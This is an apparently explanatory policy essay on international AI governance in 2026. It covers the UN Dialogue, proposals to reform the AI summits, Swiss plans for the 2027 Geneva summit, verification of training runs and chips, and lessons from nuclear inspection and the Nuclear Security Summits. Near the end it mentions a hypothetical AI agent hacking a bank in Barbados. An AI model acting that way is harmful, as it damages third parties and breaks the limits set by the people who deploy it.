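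The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues described it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Delegates discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

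The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the New Delhi declaration, with its long passages on access, was closer to what most governments want than many of its critics assumed. It also suggests that a forum in which every government has an equal say will probably not spend most of its time on loss of control.

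When experts met two weeks later to discuss the session, several called it a real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has not authorised any later sessions so far.

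On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called on governments to develop a common framework within a year. It would cover safety tests, independent checks of advanced models and the reporting of serious incidents across borders. National rules would have to be compatible but could differ. Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion.

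Berliner Zeitung noted that the appeal is not an agreement, that the closing declaration names no donors, and that there was no evidence of support from the US or Chinese government. Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

### The Oxford proposals

Just before the Paris summit, 30 researchers published the most detailed plan for repairing the AI summit series, an Oxford University policy memo titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). They argued that the series should concentrate on the governance of advanced AI because no other forum did, and worried that wider topics would draw the summits into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

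They suggested dividing each summit into two tracks:

- **Track 1** would deal with advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, and the leading labs would attend, perhaps as observers. Any political declaration would normally come from this track.
- **Track 2** would deal with using AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda, and many more countries could attend.

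Three consecutive hosts would plan the Track 1 agenda together, so that each summit took up the previous one's unfinished work. A small permanent team would keep records and support the host's staff. Officials and technical experts would meet between the yearly summits to review progress on earlier promises.

Velasco and colleagues advised against a large independent secretariat for now, because governments would have to negotiate its funding and might not trust its host. China, for example, might not trust a secretariat housed at the OECD, since it isn't a member. They wanted the summit series to share information and coordinate meeting dates with the UN, and to leave broader questions about AI to the UN.

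The plan would probably have helped after Seoul, when a permanent team could have asked the French organisers what they intended to do with the ministers' unfinished work on risk thresholds. The team could not have forced Emmanuel Macron to include the subject, and the researchers acknowledged that political will matters more than institutional design. The non-profit Partnership on AI has promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track summit commitments itself, but a government is more likely to answer questions from a body it helped to create.

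The membership proposal is weaker. The possible Track 1 members in the memo are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. None is in Africa or Latin America. Only Track 1 members could host, so the summit could never be held in either region, although the researchers wanted it to rotate around the world. Switzerland is not on the list either, so under this plan it could not have bid for the 2027 summit. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, a company that would gain a place in the talks.

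In July 2026 some of the same researchers published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They found that the series had grown but still depended on each host's agenda and a makeshift secretariat. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and regular technical meetings, so that bigger public events would not crowd out work on frontier AI.

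### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss government wants the June 2027 summit to promote AI as a source of prosperity and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It hopes for partnerships and joint projects that outlast the summit, and estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Private sponsors may pay part of this, but the government has promised that their money will not influence the agenda or the political results.

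Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that it decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to limit costs. A technology minister usually cannot promise a change in defence or trade policy, and chief executives may be less eager to come if no president does. But ministers have more time than leaders for technical detail, which would suit early work on the Manchester Compact.

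In October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, asked the government to focus the summit on extreme risks, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. They also asked it to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Their motions call for Switzerland to work towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the most capable models and a network that provides independent evaluation and verification.

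cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the government said in November it was ready to accept these motions but gave no reasons. The National Council still has to vote on them. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the government opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, despite sharing some of its aims. It seems willing to promote standards in Geneva but more reluctant to seek rules.

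Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants as little regulation as possible. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* quotes him as saying in July that presenting a minimal form of governance was the UN's job. But the UN's Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and its next session comes a month before the Geneva summit. Neither the summit's host nor the UN will produce any governance if the host leaves it to the UN and the UN only holds a discussion.

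Switzerland has also promised continuity with India's summit and cooperation with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028. This arrangement resembles the group of three hosts that the Oxford researchers recommended. But a host that continued faithfully from New Delhi would start from a declaration that contains nothing about severe risk. Governments have not announced any host after 2028.

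### What inspectors would have to check

The leaders who signed the September call asked the UN to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. No existing forum does this for frontier AI. Such an institution would have to check large training runs, the chips they require and the results of safety tests.

An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can work out the largest training run it could have completed since the last visit. Suppose governments agreed to inspect every run above 10²⁶ calculations, and that one advanced chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 would take about 290 days. The larger site would also use more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide.

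It is harder to find out what the chips were doing, because a lab can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Researchers have proposed that labs keep a secure record of each training run, with copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a short stretch at random, repeat it and check whether they got nearly the same weights. To catch unrecorded runs, they would compare all the recorded work with what the site's chips could have done in that time.

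Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones, so its production figures would be a good starting point. Inspectors could then record each chip's serial number and make unannounced visits. Their records would still be missing smuggled chips and chips made in new factories in countries that refused to take part.

Inspectors also need a way to confirm that a company tested the same model it is selling. A mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights can show this without revealing the weights, because changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. But developers update their models often, and the fingerprint does not show whether an update corrected a small fault or removed the safeguards. To find out, inspectors would have to repeat the most important tests themselves, with enough computing power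 to make the results reliable.

### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection breaks down

The comparison with the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, works best for hardware. Uranium enrichment plants and frontier data centres are both expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors know roughly where to look. IAEA inspectors have also worked inside sensitive sites under confidentiality rules for decades, which should reassure labs that worry about trade secrets. The agency cannot shut a plant down, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, and that threat gives governments some reason not to cheat.

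The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves, because a lab could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy on a drive.

Limits on computing power also go out of date, because developers need less and less of it to build a model with the same ability, whereas the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. If the computing power needed halved every year, after three years a lab could stay just under a fixed limit and build a model that would once have required eight times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary companies under inspection.

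The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, are among those that accept the least nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. It exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including these two, which let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya thoroughly, but would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments for each site it inspected there.

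Nuclear inspection also took a long time to build. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty that required most countries to accept full inspections came into force in 1970. Even then, inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments had declared. The IAEA developed much stronger powers to look for undeclared activity only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

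Gerhard Andrey, one of the Swiss MPs behind the October motions, offers banking as another model in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*. For more than 50 years, bank supervisors have met in Basel to agree standards for the world's banks. The standards have no legal force of their own, but governments write them into national law and their regulators enforce them. Andrey thinks Geneva could do the same for the riskiest AI, with a Swiss institute as an independent tester.

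Something like this is more achievable than an AI version of the IAEA, because foreign inspectors would not have to enter American or Chinese labs. It would still depend on strong national regulators, which Britain and the US federal government do not yet have for frontier AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel rules allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate some of their risks, and many of those estimates were far too low. AI companies that choose their own thresholds and run their own tests are in a similar position.

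### What leaders achieved at the Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a good test of whether leaders can achieve much without writing a new treaty. They aimed to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. Barack Obama held the first in Washington in 2010, with 47 countries. Others followed in Seoul and The Hague, and the series ended in Washington in 2016.

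The joint communiqués of the nuclear security summits were cautious and non-binding, like the AI summit declarations. Much of the progress came from promises that individual countries brought to the summits. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in 2012, just before the Seoul summit. In 2016 Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for about 150 nuclear weapons.

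The format of the nuclear security summits helped because leaders knew that they would meet again in two years and that others would ask what they had done. It also let groups of countries go further than the rest without waiting for consensus. In 2014, 35 of the 53 countries at the summit in The Hague, but not Russia, promised to put the IAEA's security guidelines into their national rules.

In 2005, countries agreed to strengthen a treaty on protecting nuclear material, but too few ratified the change for it to take effect. Repeated pressure at the summits also helped secure the ratifications still needed, and the change took effect in May 2016.

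The nuclear security summits barely touched military stockpiles, which held most of the world's weapons-usable material, and Russia stayed away from the last one. Once the series ended, the IAEA and other organisations took over the remaining work, and leaders no longer had to explain at another summit why they had not finished what they promised.

AI summits could copy the individual promises fairly easily. At Geneva, a government might promise to require its labs to report serious incidents within three days, or to give a safety institute a legal right to test models before release. Outsiders could check either promise a year later.

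The removal of uranium would be much harder to copy. The uranium was often fuel from an old research reactor. It was costly to guard, and the United States often helped pay to remove it. A frontier model, by contrast, may be its owner's most valuable possession. Leaders could get plenty of promises to test and report, but a promise to give something up would take far more money or pressure.

### Small groups or everyone?

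Small groups can work in more detail and protect secrets more easily. A group that included the United States, China, Britain and the EU would cover most frontier developers, so its rules would have a large effect even if nobody else joined.

The latest negotiations on autonomous weapons show that a large forum can stall. On 21 November, after a night of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention could not agree to start negotiating a binding ban on the most dangerous types. Almost 100 countries wanted those negotiations, but others, including the United States, opposed them, according to finanzen.at's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026). Government experts will continue talking until 2028.

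This is a better argument against requiring consensus than against inviting everyone. Any useful small group on frontier AI would also include the United States, which could block an agreement there just as easily. A smaller membership removes minor objections, but not those from a country the agreement needs.

Small groups can also turn into rival clubs. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. A month earlier, the United States had expanded Pax Silica, its partnership on the supply of chips and minerals, to 24 signatories. Neither group is likely to produce rules that bind both China and the United States. The AI summits still attract both governments, so it would be a mistake to let them become another rival club.

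If every country were a member, developers could not escape the rules by moving to another country. Countries that might be harmed by an accident in a foreign lab would also have a say. Mottley asked in Bridgetown whether an AI lab should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and she thought it should. She also wanted her government to buy AI systems only if they could be switched off.

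Equal membership does not guarantee an equal voice. In Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, campaigners have already warned about the cost of attending a summit in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and the difficulty of getting visas. A small country may also have only one or two diplomats covering AI, who cannot follow the UN Dialogue, the Geneva preparations and a dozen other meetings at once.

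The right number of countries depends on the task. A few countries with testing institutes can develop methods for evaluating models and try out inspections, provided they publish the results and let others join on known terms. Incident reporting should be open to every country from the start, because the bank in Barbados needs a warning within hours whether or not its government takes part in the summit.
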